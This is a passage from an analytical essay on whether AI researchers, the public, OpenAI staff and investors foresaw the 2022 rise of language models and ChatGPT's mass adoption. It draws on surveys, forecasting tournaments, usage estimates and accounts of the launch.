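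The 17% who agreed are not a measure of how many researchers expected the surge, because the full statement covered any important real-world application of NLP and any computing power and data that could exist this century. A researcher who expected something like ChatGPT within the year could have rejected the statement because they thought scaling would fail on a single problem. The 72% who thought that the field focused too much on scale were judging what it should prioritise as well as what scaling could achieve. They also tended to think that private companies had too much influence and to worry about the carbon footprint of training, and neither view implies that scaling would fail.

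Two other answers were closer to predictions. The largest group of respondents (33%) expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, though respondents had thought their colleagues would choose more hardware and data. And 30% expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, though only 7% fully agreed with this. They gave these answers six months before the largest wave of public interest the field had ever had. It is too early to judge either prediction, and a researcher could expect a winter because progress would stall or because a few companies would take over the field.

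Most respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough, but 57% called recent large-scale models significant steps toward artificial general intelligence, and 73% thought AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also correctly recognized industry's power in the field, and 82% expected industry rather than universities to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years.

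Of the respondents, 73% worked at universities, 58% were based in the United States, and 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter. Academics were much more likely than people in industry to say that private firms had too much influence (82% against 58%), so a sample with more staff from Google or OpenAI might have been more favorable to scaling. The survey would still have recorded the majority view among academics, whom journalists and governments usually ask.

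### How researchers revised their forecasts

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked the same questions again. They contacted people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues instead of two, offered them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The even-chance date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift took little more than a year, whereas the date had moved by one year in the previous six years. The even-chance date for automating all occupations became 48 years earlier, moving to 2116.

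Neither the larger sample nor the wording of the questions explains the change. Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among respondents who had published at the two original conferences. People who named years put HLMI 17 years away and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, but even the longer estimate was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022.

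Forecasts for the milestones moved much less. Of the 32 in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and on average they moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average wait had shortened by about two years. That is still a modest correction after a single product had met five of these milestones at once.

In the researchers' statistical tests, forecasts for seven of the 32 milestones moved earlier by an amount that would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Five of those seven involve speech or writing, including answering open-ended questions, answering questions without a definite answer and writing a bestseller. With 32 tests, one or two such results would be normal even if nobody had changed their mind, so a few of the seven may be luck. The poker forecast moved by only about a year, well within what chance could produce, so a typical respondent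 apparently still thought of the milestone as a future achievement four years after AI had reached it.

Of the four occupations the survey asked about by name, researchers' predictions changed most for their own. Among people who named years, the predicted date when a machine could replace an AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier, with a margin of error of roughly 13 years. The predicted date for truck drivers hardly changed.

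A revised forecast is some evidence of surprise, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Someone who had fully expected ChatGPT would have had little reason to change a forecast when it came. A large revision doesn't prove astonishment, because even a predicted event can remove doubt, as PaLM did for some Metaculus users. But if ChatGPT had only removed doubt, GPT-3 and PaLM should have moved the researchers' forecasts too, and the 2022 survey shows almost no change in HLMI forecasts after both. The typical researcher seems to have reconsidered only once the technology had become a public sensation.

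It is unclear exactly why the researchers changed their minds. Between the two surveys, they had seen GPT-4 and several rival chatbots, two widely publicised open letters on the dangers of AI, and the first serious moves toward regulation. Some may have revised their dates because the models were better than they had expected, and others because people around them were suddenly discussing the question. Either reason could produce the same revision, but only the first involves learning something new about what the models could do.

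## What the public expected before ChatGPT

Pollsters mostly asked the public how they felt about AI, and those answers can't be checked against the events of 2022. They rarely asked about tasks as specific as those described to the AI researchers, such as writing a history essay or a piece of Python code.

### What pollsters asked

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) went online on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. By January 2024 it had grown to 45 surveys, only about ten of them from 2022 or earlier.

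Most of those ten were about attitudes: whether AI would do more good than harm, whether governments should regulate it, and whom people trusted to develop it. In November 2021, for example, the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. The answers don't show whether a worried respondent expected, say, chatbots within a year or facial recognition on every street.

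Public attitudes toward AI also seem to have depended little on what it could do. In the oldest survey on the list, 42% thought AI would do more harm than good, and 11% thought it would do more good than harm. When Monmouth University polled Americans in January 2023, 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, but the shares were almost the same, at 41% and 9%.

A few pollsters asked people what they expected from AI and robots. In 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University found that 76% of 3,297 respondents expected AI to fundamentally change how people work and live within ten years. In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a think tank, asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years, and 52% said it was very or somewhat likely.

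AI Impacts gives no results from these early surveys about machines that write or converse. The first one it gives on that subject is from a YouGov poll of 27 January 2023, which asked whether AI-based text generation was good for society, not what it would be able to do. Two older Pew surveys did ask about future abilities, but over long periods. The 2010 survey asked about computers that converse within 40 years, and the 2014 survey asked about computers that create novels and paintings within 50 years.

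Predictions for the coming year were rarer still. Every autumn the polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries what they expect to happen in the following year. For *Global Advisor 2022 Predictions* (2021), Ipsos interviewed 22,023 adults in 33 markets between 22 October and 5 November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Neither of the two items in the technology section was about generative AI. One was about whether many more people would live their lives in virtual worlds, and the other was about whether governments would introduce strict rules for large technology companies. AI appeared only among the global threats, as a rogue program that nobody could shut down.

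### Daily life in three to five years

In November and December 2021, Ipsos surveyed 19,504 adults online in 28 countries for the World Economic Forum. Ipsos first told respondents that AI meant "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". It then asked whether they agreed with several statements, including that products and services using AI would profoundly change their daily life in the next three to five years.

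On average across the countries, 60% agreed, according to Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Agreement was highest in China and Saudi Arabia (80%), lowest in Canada and Germany (44%), and 46% in the United States. The average counts every country equally, regardless of population, and in a dozen countries, including China and India, respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

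The 60% did not necessarily foresee generative AI, although ChatGPT arrived a year after the survey and the question covered late 2024 to late 2026. Ipsos also asked about the past, and 49% agreed that AI had *already* profoundly changed their daily life in the previous three to five years. They must have meant things like recommendations, maps and voice assistants, because hardly anyone knowingly used a language model in 2021. People who considered that a profound change could have expected another from a few more products of the same kind. In all 28 countries, more people expected a profound change than reported one, but the gap was usually modest. It was 10 points in the United States and 7 in China. Japan had the largest gap, with 30% reporting a change and 53% expecting one.

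Respondents also chose the parts of life that they expected AI to change most for their families. Education came first with 35%, narrowly ahead of safety (33%), employment (32%), shopping (31%) and transport (30%). That ranking looks good in hindsight, given how quickly schools had to deal with ChatGPT, but in the United States shopping and transport both came ahead of education. Respondents would probably have agreed more on where AI would matter if they had had a particular kind of product in mind.

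### An even chance by 2026

The closest thing to a proper forecast by the public is from 2018. Baobao Zhang, who also led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans online for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. They received 2,387 responses, which they reduced to a sample of 2,000 (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*).

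GovAI's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as machines that can do almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human at each task. The tasks include "asking subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask", the only part of the definition that suggests a machine that converses. Respondents gave the probability that someone would build such machines within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows their answers, as reported in the chapter.

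| Respondents | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000: median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| All 2,000: middle half of answers | 30–70% | 50–88% | 70–97% |
| 195 with a degree in computer science or engineering: median | 50% | 70% | 73% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the same method as Grace and her colleagues had in 2016. The public's even-chance date was 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

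Some of that 35-year gap could come from the definitions, since the researchers were asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for this to explain. They also cited a pilot survey from July 2017, in which Americans recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, gave a median chance of 44% by 2027. GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' definition, and Zhang repeated this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. But the definition printed in the chapter requires only "the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to meet, so the pilot can't settle whether the wording mattered.

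Zhang told her interviewer that she was asking AI researchers the question again to make the results more comparable. In that survey, Zhang and colleagues found that newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. The form of the question doesn't explain the gap between researchers and the public either. Researchers who had given probabilities in 2016 put the chance within twenty years at 10%, compared with the public's 70%.

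Taken literally, the public's forecast predicts much of the surge. A machine that does almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person can write a decent school essay, so anyone who saw an even chance of such a machine by 2026 should have seen at least an even chance of AI writing that essay by then. That would match the forecast of researchers in 2016, who expected the essay in late 2025. But people often don't work out what their beliefs imply. Even the researchers, who had thought about AI far more, gave incompatible dates for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations.

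The researchers' later revision also seems to favour the public. After ChatGPT, they moved the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance from 2060 to 2047, closer to the public's 2026 but still 21 years later. Whether 2026 was a good forecast is a separate question, and a single outcome can't refute a 50% probability. The public's early date counts as anticipating the surge only if it came from knowing something about AI.

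### Whether early dates show foresight

In 2018 the public had very little evidence on which to base a forecast. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, and no general-purpose chatbot impressed people for long. People who gave an early date might therefore have been expressing a general belief that technology moves fast. If so, people should have been just as hopeful about other inventions. Pew's two older surveys can be used to check this, because interviewers read out a list of possible developments in random order.

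Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) surveyed 1,546 adults by telephone on 21–26 April 2010. Half of the sample, 779 people, was asked the question about conversation, so its margin of error is 4.5 points. Pew's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) surveyed 1,001 adults by telephone on 13–18 February 2014, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

| Development | Deadline | Will definitely or probably happen |
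|---|---|---|
| Computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being | 2050 | 81% |
| A cure for cancer | 2050 | 71% |
| Artificial arms and legs that perform better than natural ones | 2050 | 66% |
| Astronauts on Mars | 2050 | 63% |
| Scientists reading thoughts from brain scans | 2050 | 42% |
| Organs custom-made in a laboratory for transplant | 2064 | 81% |
| Computers that match people at producing important art, for example novels, films or music | 2064 | 51% |
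| Teleportation of objects | 2064 | 39% |
| Long-term colonies on another planet | 2064 | 33% |
| Human control of the weather | 2064 | 19% |

The best evidence that the public expected anything like ChatGPT is a Pew survey from 2010, twelve years before its release. In it, 81% of respondents said that computers able to hold a conversation would definitely or probably come, which ranked first among the ten scientific and technical advances that Pew grouped together. Respondents were clearly not saying yes to everything, or to everything they knew from films, since far fewer expected teleportation. Still, only 28% thought that conversational computers would definitely come, and the rest of the 81% chose "probably". Someone who expected the first good chatbot in 2049 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2022, so the survey shows that most Americans thought the ability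 would come eventually, but not when they expected it.

The public was almost evenly divided on art, with 45% expecting that computers would not match people by 2064. College graduates were more sceptical, at 59%. DALL-E 2 was released eight years after the survey. It is debatable whether its pictures count as *important* works of art, and the forecast still had 42 years left, so neither side has been proved wrong yet. The graduates' doubts suggest that general education gave people no advantage in anticipating image generators.

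The public's sense of timing looks worse in the one-year predictions, which test it more directly. In late 2021, 57% of Ipsos' respondents thought it likely that many more people would live their lives in virtual worlds in 2022. Fewer thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause significant havoc around the world (27%), that an asteroid would hit the Earth (16%) or that aliens would visit (14%). World Economic Forum (2023) reported that the rogue-AI figure was again 27% in Ipsos' predictions for 2023, after generative AI's most eventful year to that point.

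The countries most inclined to expect a rogue AI in 2022 were Malaysia (53%), India (46%) and Turkey (43%), and the same three, in the same order, were the most inclined to expect an asteroid. Hungarians were the least likely to expect a rogue AI, at 15%, and tied with the Japanese as the least likely to expect an asteroid. Since no country has special knowledge of both subjects, much of the variation probably reflects how readily people in each country call any dramatic event likely. The same habit would also lead them to give early dates for advanced AI.

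Other respondents may have had no view at all. The GovAI table has a forecast from all 2,000 respondents, although 18% chose "I don't know" when the same survey asked whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity. Some of them must have given a forecast with little basis. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Pew's Eileen Yam said that as many as a fifth of people sometimes choose "not sure" when pollsters offer it on questions about AI. A quarter did so in the Brookings survey on robots. Excluding them raises the share who thought robots were likely to take over most activities from 52% to 69%, so a survey without that option can make the public look considerably more confident.

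People without an opinion often answer "fifty-fifty" when asked for a probability. The median for 2028 was 54%, close enough to suggest that some respondents may have done this. If GovAI had asked about 5 years instead of 10, it might have got a similar number and therefore an even earlier date. Nobody tested this, but it would fit the AI researchers' answers about the history essay, which barely changed when the periods became much shorter.

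The general public's dates were also earlier than those of people who had shown some interest in AI. GovAI cites a study by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, in which readers of a news article about AI gave the machines an even chance of arriving by 2039, while experts gave 2061. In GovAI's own sample, people with a technical degree were less confident than others that the machines would arrive by 2068. Perhaps people who know more notice obstacles that turn out not to matter much, as researchers may have done with language. The pattern makes it hard to argue that the public gave early dates because it was well informed.

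In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, asked American voters when they expected artificial general intelligence. AI Impacts reports that 54% said within five years, which again means by about 2028. The wording was different, and 54% is a share of voters, not a median probability, so the match between the two numbers is accidental. But the public's expected date seems not to have become much earlier after ChatGPT, while the researchers' moved 13 years earlier. The public could have foreseen ChatGPT, or its answers could never have depended on evidence. Given the asteroids and the missing "don't know" option, the second explanation seems more likely for most respondents, though a minority may well have had good reasons for an early date.

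### The educated public in the XPT

The organisers of the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, also collected forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public. This is the only case where ordinary people and specialists answered the same questions and those questions have since been settled. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

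The score covers all 38 settled questions, which dealt with bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The institute's summary gives the AI benchmark forecasts of superforecasters and experts, but not those of the public. The public could have scored poorly overall and still forecast AI well, especially because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen.

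Suppose a contest has ten questions. Nine are about disasters that never come, and one is about a leap in AI that does. Carla gives every event a 30% chance. Dan gives each disaster 2% and the leap 10%. Carla was much closer on AI, but Dan wins the contest because his Brier score is lower, at 0.08 to her 0.13. The Ipsos answers suggest that many people resemble Carla, since 34% of respondents thought it likely that somebody would use nuclear weapons in 2022. The overall score of the XPT's public sample is no evidence either way on whether it beat the superforecasters on MATH or MMLU.

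In a survey of 2,052 people by Public First, a research company, 42% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 35% about as quickly and 6% more slowly, AI Impacts reports. Public First published the survey on 19 March 2023, five days after the release of GPT-4. Respondents were recalling their earlier expectations, and no poll had asked the public beforehand how soon a machine would write or converse well, so nobody can check whether those expectations had been accurate.

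## Whether anyone expected a chatbot with mass use

The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI employees who knew about ChatGPT's launch had started a betting pool on how many users it would have in its first week (quoted in Willison, 2023). The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, so even that guess was too low by a factor of at least ten.

The betting pool is better evidence than most of what OpenAI's staff have said since, because bettors had to name a number beforehand. But the story comes from one unnamed employee, who told it about a year later.

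### What OpenAI's staff expected

OpenAI's leaders presented ChatGPT inside the company as a "low-key research preview", according to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*, which credits The Atlantic. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that employees were putting the phrase on laptop stickers, and TIME used it in January 2024. Greg Brockman still used it in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

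The "preview" label is weak evidence of low expectations. Calling a product a preview also protects a company when the product makes mistakes, and ChatGPT made many. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's Liam Fedus said that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". In the announcement posts reproduced by Willison (2025), Sam Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" with many limitations, but he also wrote that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

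OpenAI's preparations are more informative. Users in Japan overloaded the servers while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Brockman recalls that the login system became a bottleneck, and that staff hurried to move more efficient code from the research side into the public service. That code already existed, so OpenAI would presumably have moved it before the launch if it had expected a million users in a week.

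OpenAI also came close to not releasing ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that a team began building it in early 2022 largely to improve language models, since conversations would supply constant feedback for training. Beta testers didn't take to it because they weren't sure what to talk about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for experts in particular fields, lacked the right data, and went back to the general one almost as a last resort. Staff recalled on OpenAI's podcast in 2025 that they were still deciding the night before whether to launch. Nick Turley, who managed the project, thought it would last a month. He told Witt, a historian of the chip company Nvidia, that the plan had been to wind the demo down and use what they learned to build "the real product".

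Brockman's explanation is that the staff had already seen GPT-4, which finished training around August 2022. Next to it, they noticed only the flaws of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They were also paying about 200 people to test the chatbot, which gave them little reason to expect public demand. He expected GPT-4 to take off and saw ChatGPT as a chance to test the servers first. If that is right, OpenAI did foresee mass use of a language model, but expected it to come from GPT-4, a few months later than it did. This is a much smaller mistake than the betting pool suggests. But Brockman gave this account almost four years later, when GPT-4's success was well known. In January 2023 he told Kahn only that he hadn't known whether ChatGPT would work.

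OpenAI had some evidence that people would like a chatbot. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, recalls that developers enjoyed talking to the model in the "playground", a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models, and that this gave the company the idea for a demo. Recruited testers, however, didn't know what to say to the model. Giving more weight to the testers was not an obvious mistake, because people who seek out a page for programmers are usually a poor guide to what everyone else will like.

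John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said in early 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become mainstream. Altman told an audience that January that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". An order of magnitude fewer users would have been about 100,000 in the first five days, the same as the highest guess in the pool.

OpenAI's executives had some reason to exaggerate their surprise, because an accidental success looks better than a stunt staged for investors. The company was raising a large sum of money when it released ChatGPT, and Kahn mentions that a cynic might connect the two, though OpenAI denied any connection. Still, the overloaded servers and the bets fit real surprise much better than a planned sensation.

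### How many people used it

OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days. The other figures from that winter came from outsiders and vary widely. Forbes made its own estimate in *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023), while most other reports relied on the bank UBS. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a higher UBS figure than Reuters does.

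| Period | Users | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million | OpenAI |
| By the end of December 2022 | 57 million | UBS estimate, reported by ITIF |
| Early 2023 | More than 5 million | Forbes estimate |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | UBS estimate, reported by Reuters |
| Less than three months after launch | 123 million a month | UBS estimate, reported by Wodecki |
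| Around late 2023 | About 100 million a week | OpenAI, according to Altman |

The Forbes and UBS estimates can't both be right. UBS estimated an average of 13 million visitors a *day* in January, more than twice the Forbes total. Its data came from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. Traffic figures may count someone with a phone and a laptop twice, and may include people who left because the site was full. These problems could make the 100 million estimate too high, but they seem unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

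Even if UBS was right, most of the January visitors were not heavy users. With 13 million visitors a day for 31 days, each of the 100 million monthly users came on about four days on average. Many were probably just curious. OpenAI later reported about as many users in a week as UBS had estimated for a month, though a sceptic in February 2023 could reasonably have expected the number to fall once people had tried the chatbot. By July 2025 around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*.

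OpenAI kept underestimating demand after the launch. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 forecast revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so in a growing company it exceeds actual revenue for the year. But if revenue started 2023 at a yearly rate of $30 million, roughly the total projected for 2022, and grew by the same percentage every month to reach a rate of $2 billion by the end of the year, the total for 2023 would still be about $470 million, more than twice the forecast.

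### A small technical step

MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) described the chatbot as an overnight sensation built on decades of research. ChatGPT's most important parts were much more recent, but they also predated November 2022. GPT-3.5 had existed since early that year, and OpenAI had described its method of training from human feedback in January.

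People rank a language model's answers, and developers train a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until the second model rates its answers highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

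Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's customers could already use models that gave a useful answer to a direct question. With earlier models, a user had to write an elaborate prompt with examples, according to a summary of an interview with Schulman in TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on conversations and put the model on a free page that didn't look like a tool for programmers.

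ChatGPT's release made little difference to the benchmark results that forecasters were following. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, scored lower on MMLU than Google's Flan-PaLM had in October, and Minerva still held the MATH record. Someone who had correctly predicted every new record on both tests would have had no reason to expect anything unusual on 30 November. ChatGPT had a million users within days, although the models with the best scores had few.

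Benchmark forecasts still had some bearing on mass use. A chatbot built on GPT-2 would have become incoherent within a few sentences, so anyone who foresaw the rise in scores knew roughly when a popular chatbot would become possible. To predict mass use, they also had to predict that a company would offer one to everybody and that people would like it. Suppose a forecaster in July 2022 was 90% sure that the models would be good enough by the end of the year. Suppose she also gave a 50% chance that, if they were, a company would put one on a free public page, and a 30% chance that, if that happened, it would become a mass product. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%, so she could be almost certain about the ability and still think a popular chatbot unlikely that year. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast MMLU well that July, and they deserve credit for predicting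 ability, but not for predicting ChatGPT's popularity.

### Chatbots that other companies already had

Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient, and newspapers around the world covered the story. This should have been a hint that chatbots could fascinate people with no interest in AI research. In August Google opened an app called AI Test Kitchen, which let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a few restricted exercises, including one limited to conversation about dogs.

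Google's caution does not show that it expected little demand. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told employees that wrong answers from a chatbot could damage the company's reputation, so it had to move more conservatively than a start-up. This was a convenient explanation two weeks after a rival's success. But the risk Dean described would grow with the number of users, so a company that expected millions of them could have held LaMDA back for this reason.

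Google may have misjudged what people would use a chatbot for. According to the summary of Schulman's interview, LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were built to chat in the voice of a persona and were used for fun, not for tasks such as reorganising computer code. Schulman worked for a competitor, so his description may not be entirely fair. Kahn writes that Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that its managers had not planned for a rival's success with the public.

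Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further than Google. On 5 August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that any adult in the United States could talk to on a free web page. Its model was as large as GPT-3. Journalists mostly used it for amusement, getting it to criticise Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. BlenderBot 3 didn't become a mass product, and its release doesn't show that Meta expected one, because the company said it wanted to collect conversations for research.

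Meta released BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot, almost four months before ChatGPT, which suggests that ChatGPT did not succeed only because it was free and conversational. ChatGPT was much better at doing what users asked, and that probably made the difference. MMLU and MATH were not designed to measure this improvement in ability. ChatGPT was a small technical step from GPT-3.5, but it looked like a large improvement over BlenderBot 3 to anybody who tried both.

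On 15 November 2022 Meta put a second language model, Galactica, online. It was trained on millions of scientific papers and meant to help researchers summarise the literature and write articles. Scientists soon showed that it invented references and wrote confident nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down after about two days, less than two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which had the same weakness. Witt writes that earlier attempts to offer language models to consumers had met with indifference or even hostility, and anyone judging by those attempts would have expected ChatGPT to fail. OpenAI's low guesses were therefore reasonable, though wrong.

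Character.AI was the clearest bet on demand for chatbots. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on Google's chatbots and left in 2021 to start the company. In September 2022 they opened a public test version where people could talk with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. Giving up a job at Google to build chatbots is better evidence of expecting an audience than anything Google or Meta did that year. But the founders expected people to want chatbots mainly for entertainment and companionship, much as Kokotajlo had in 2021. People used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. Kahn reports that in the first 24 hours they asked it to debug code, write a recipe for healthy cookies, answer medical questions and do their homework.

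ChatGPT's success appears to have surprised Chinese companies too, although they had invested heavily in AI over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2023). The search company Baidu and others hurried to catch up, which suggests that they had not expected a chatbot to be popular, even though they had the money and engineers to build one.

### What investors and analysts predicted in 2022

By the autumn of 2022, image generators had shown that ordinary people enjoyed using generative AI. OpenAI said in late September that DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, who were making over two million pictures a day. Until that month, people had needed to join a waiting list. A forecaster who considered a similar release of a text generator, without a waiting list, might well have guessed that it would have more than 100,000 users in its first week. Pictures are easier to show to friends than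 paragraphs, though, so the comparison might not have held.

OpenAI did make the connection, at least in part. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison, the company shelved its chatbot in the autumn and revived it in November. By then, its specialised alternatives had failed to catch on internally, and tools such as Stable Diffusion were causing a surge of activity. The bets suggest that employees didn't use the comparison to estimate how many users the chatbot would attract.

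On 19 September 2022 the venture capital firm Sequoia published *Generative AI: A Creative New World*, an essay by Sonya Huang and Pat Grady that credits GPT-3 as a co-author. It treats text, code, images and video as a single new market that could be worth trillions of dollars. It also predicts that generative AI will soon have its "killer apps", products so attractive that people adopt a technology to use them, as happened with smartphones. This proved right when ChatGPT appeared ten weeks later, sooner than most readers would have expected.

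The essay was less accurate about what such a product would be. Its examples are mostly tools for particular kinds of work, such as advertising copy, computer code and design, and do not include a general chatbot that millions of people would use for almost anything. It also predicts that text models will write final drafts better than the average person by about 2025, a date Huang and Grady marked as a guess. That was about two years too late if GPT-4's essays count. Sequoia stood to gain from enthusiasm about the start-ups it invests in, and would probably have published something hopeful whatever it privately believed. The essay's optimism is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than its details, which were only partly right.

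The 2022 edition of the *State of AI Report*, which the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth publish every October, included nine predictions for the following twelve months. One was that a large technology company would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, and Microsoft did so in January 2023. Another was that generative audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers by September 2023. None of the nine was about a chatbot for the public.

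In October 2021, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, named generative AI among its top trends for 2022. It predicted that by 2025 the technology would account for 10% of all data produced, up from less than 1%. The figure is less precise than it sounds because nobody counts the world's data by origin, and the share would depend on whether one included data such as security video. Even a correct figure would not show how many people had used generative AI, since a few companies could use it to produce enormous amounts of data automatically.

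Altman made the public statement closest to what happened. In an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, which the venture firm Greylock published in September 2022, he said that chatbots had been a good idea that came too early and could now work. He also expected that, in the coming years, language models would pose the first serious challenge to Google's search engine. He said this before ChatGPT's launch and was more specific than Sequoia about the kind of product. However, he gave no date or number of users, and he was promoting the technology his company sold. He had expected that a chatbot could be useful, but the number of people who wanted ChatGPT when it came out surprised him.

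## Why most forecasts were too slow

Most forecasts of what language models would do by 2022 or 2023 underestimated their progress. AI researchers, superforecasters and the entrants in Hypermind's contest differed in knowledge, skill and how they were paid, but all three groups expected scores that were too low or dates that were too late. No single cause explains all their errors, because a researcher who fills in a survey in fifteen minutes can go wrong for different reasons than someone forecasting a test score for money.

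### Comfortable distances

Charles Platt noticed that people who forecast human-level AI tend to put it about thirty years away, whatever the year. Alexander calls this Platt's law and thinks people choose the number for how it sounds. Nobody will ask which current project leads to a breakthrough thirty years away, the listeners may live to see it, and the forecaster will probably have retired. Someone who chooses a number this way will choose the same one six years later, so the predicted date will also move six years later.

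The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 can be used to test whether researchers had a date in mind for each milestone or only a number of years from the present. For each milestone, Alexander subtracted the date researchers gave in 2016 from the date they gave in 2022. The difference should be zero if they had a date in mind and learned nothing new, and six years if they had only a number of years in mind. The forecast for good answers to questions without a definite answer moved the full six years, from 2026 to 2032. The forecast for open-ended factual questions moved one year, from 2026 to 2027. The median shift over all 32 milestones was three years, halfway between zero and six. The average was only about one year, because researchers brought three very hard tasks forward by 14 to 29 years.

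Few milestones moved by three years, however. Nine of the 32 dates in Alexander's table moved by a year or less, and twelve moved later by at least five years. For eight of those nine, the median wait was exactly ten years in 2016 and exactly five in 2022. Half of the 2022 medians were exactly five years, and another six were exactly ten. Researchers did shorten the expected wait for some tasks, but apparently by moving from one round number to the next.

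By the summer of 2022, on Alexander's grading, seven tasks had also reached or passed the date forecast in 2016 without any system having done them, so forecasters had to name later years. Without those seven, the median shift is one year, which looks much less like Platt's law. But the new forecasts put those seven tasks about as far away as the old ones had. For example, researchers had expected laundry folding in five and a half years and now expected it in five.

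The most general forecast doesn't fit the law. Researchers put high-level machine intelligence at about 2060 in both surveys, whereas the law implies that the date would have moved later in the second. A habit of predicting that things are a fixed number of years away can also make forecasts too early, when a task turns out to be hard, as well as too late. The habit helps explain why survey answers changed so little in response to GPT-3 and PaLM, but not why the answers about language in particular were too late. It also can't explain the contest forecasts, because the organisers set the date and forecasters predicted the score.

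### Scores that had barely moved

People forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark had been warned that progress would be slow. The benchmark's creators, quoted in Planned Obsolescence, reported that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and wrote that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. Extrapolating from the scores available in 2021 gave a nearly flat line.

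"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was largely right that high scores on its benchmark would require new methods as well as larger models. Minerva was a large model, but most of its improvement came from better training text, step-by-step solutions and voting among many attempts. These arrived within about a year and a half of the benchmark. A trend line shows how scores rise with model size when the method stays the same, so it can't be used to predict when someone will find a better method. Forecasters seem to have inferred from the need for a new method that progress would take a long time, which doesn't follow.

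A forecaster could have allowed for this without changing her median. Suppose that in 2021 she gave a 75% chance that people would keep using models in the same way, which would put the record between 8% and 16%. She gave the other 25% to a new method, which could put it anywhere between 15% and 60%. Her median would be about 13%, the same as Hypermind's, but she would have given a score above 20% more than one chance in five, and a score above 50% about one chance in eighteen. According to Planned Obsolescence, Hypermind's crowd thought even 20% was extremely unlikely. Since large early gains had been common on other benchmarks, a one-in-four chance of a new method was a reasonable assumption.

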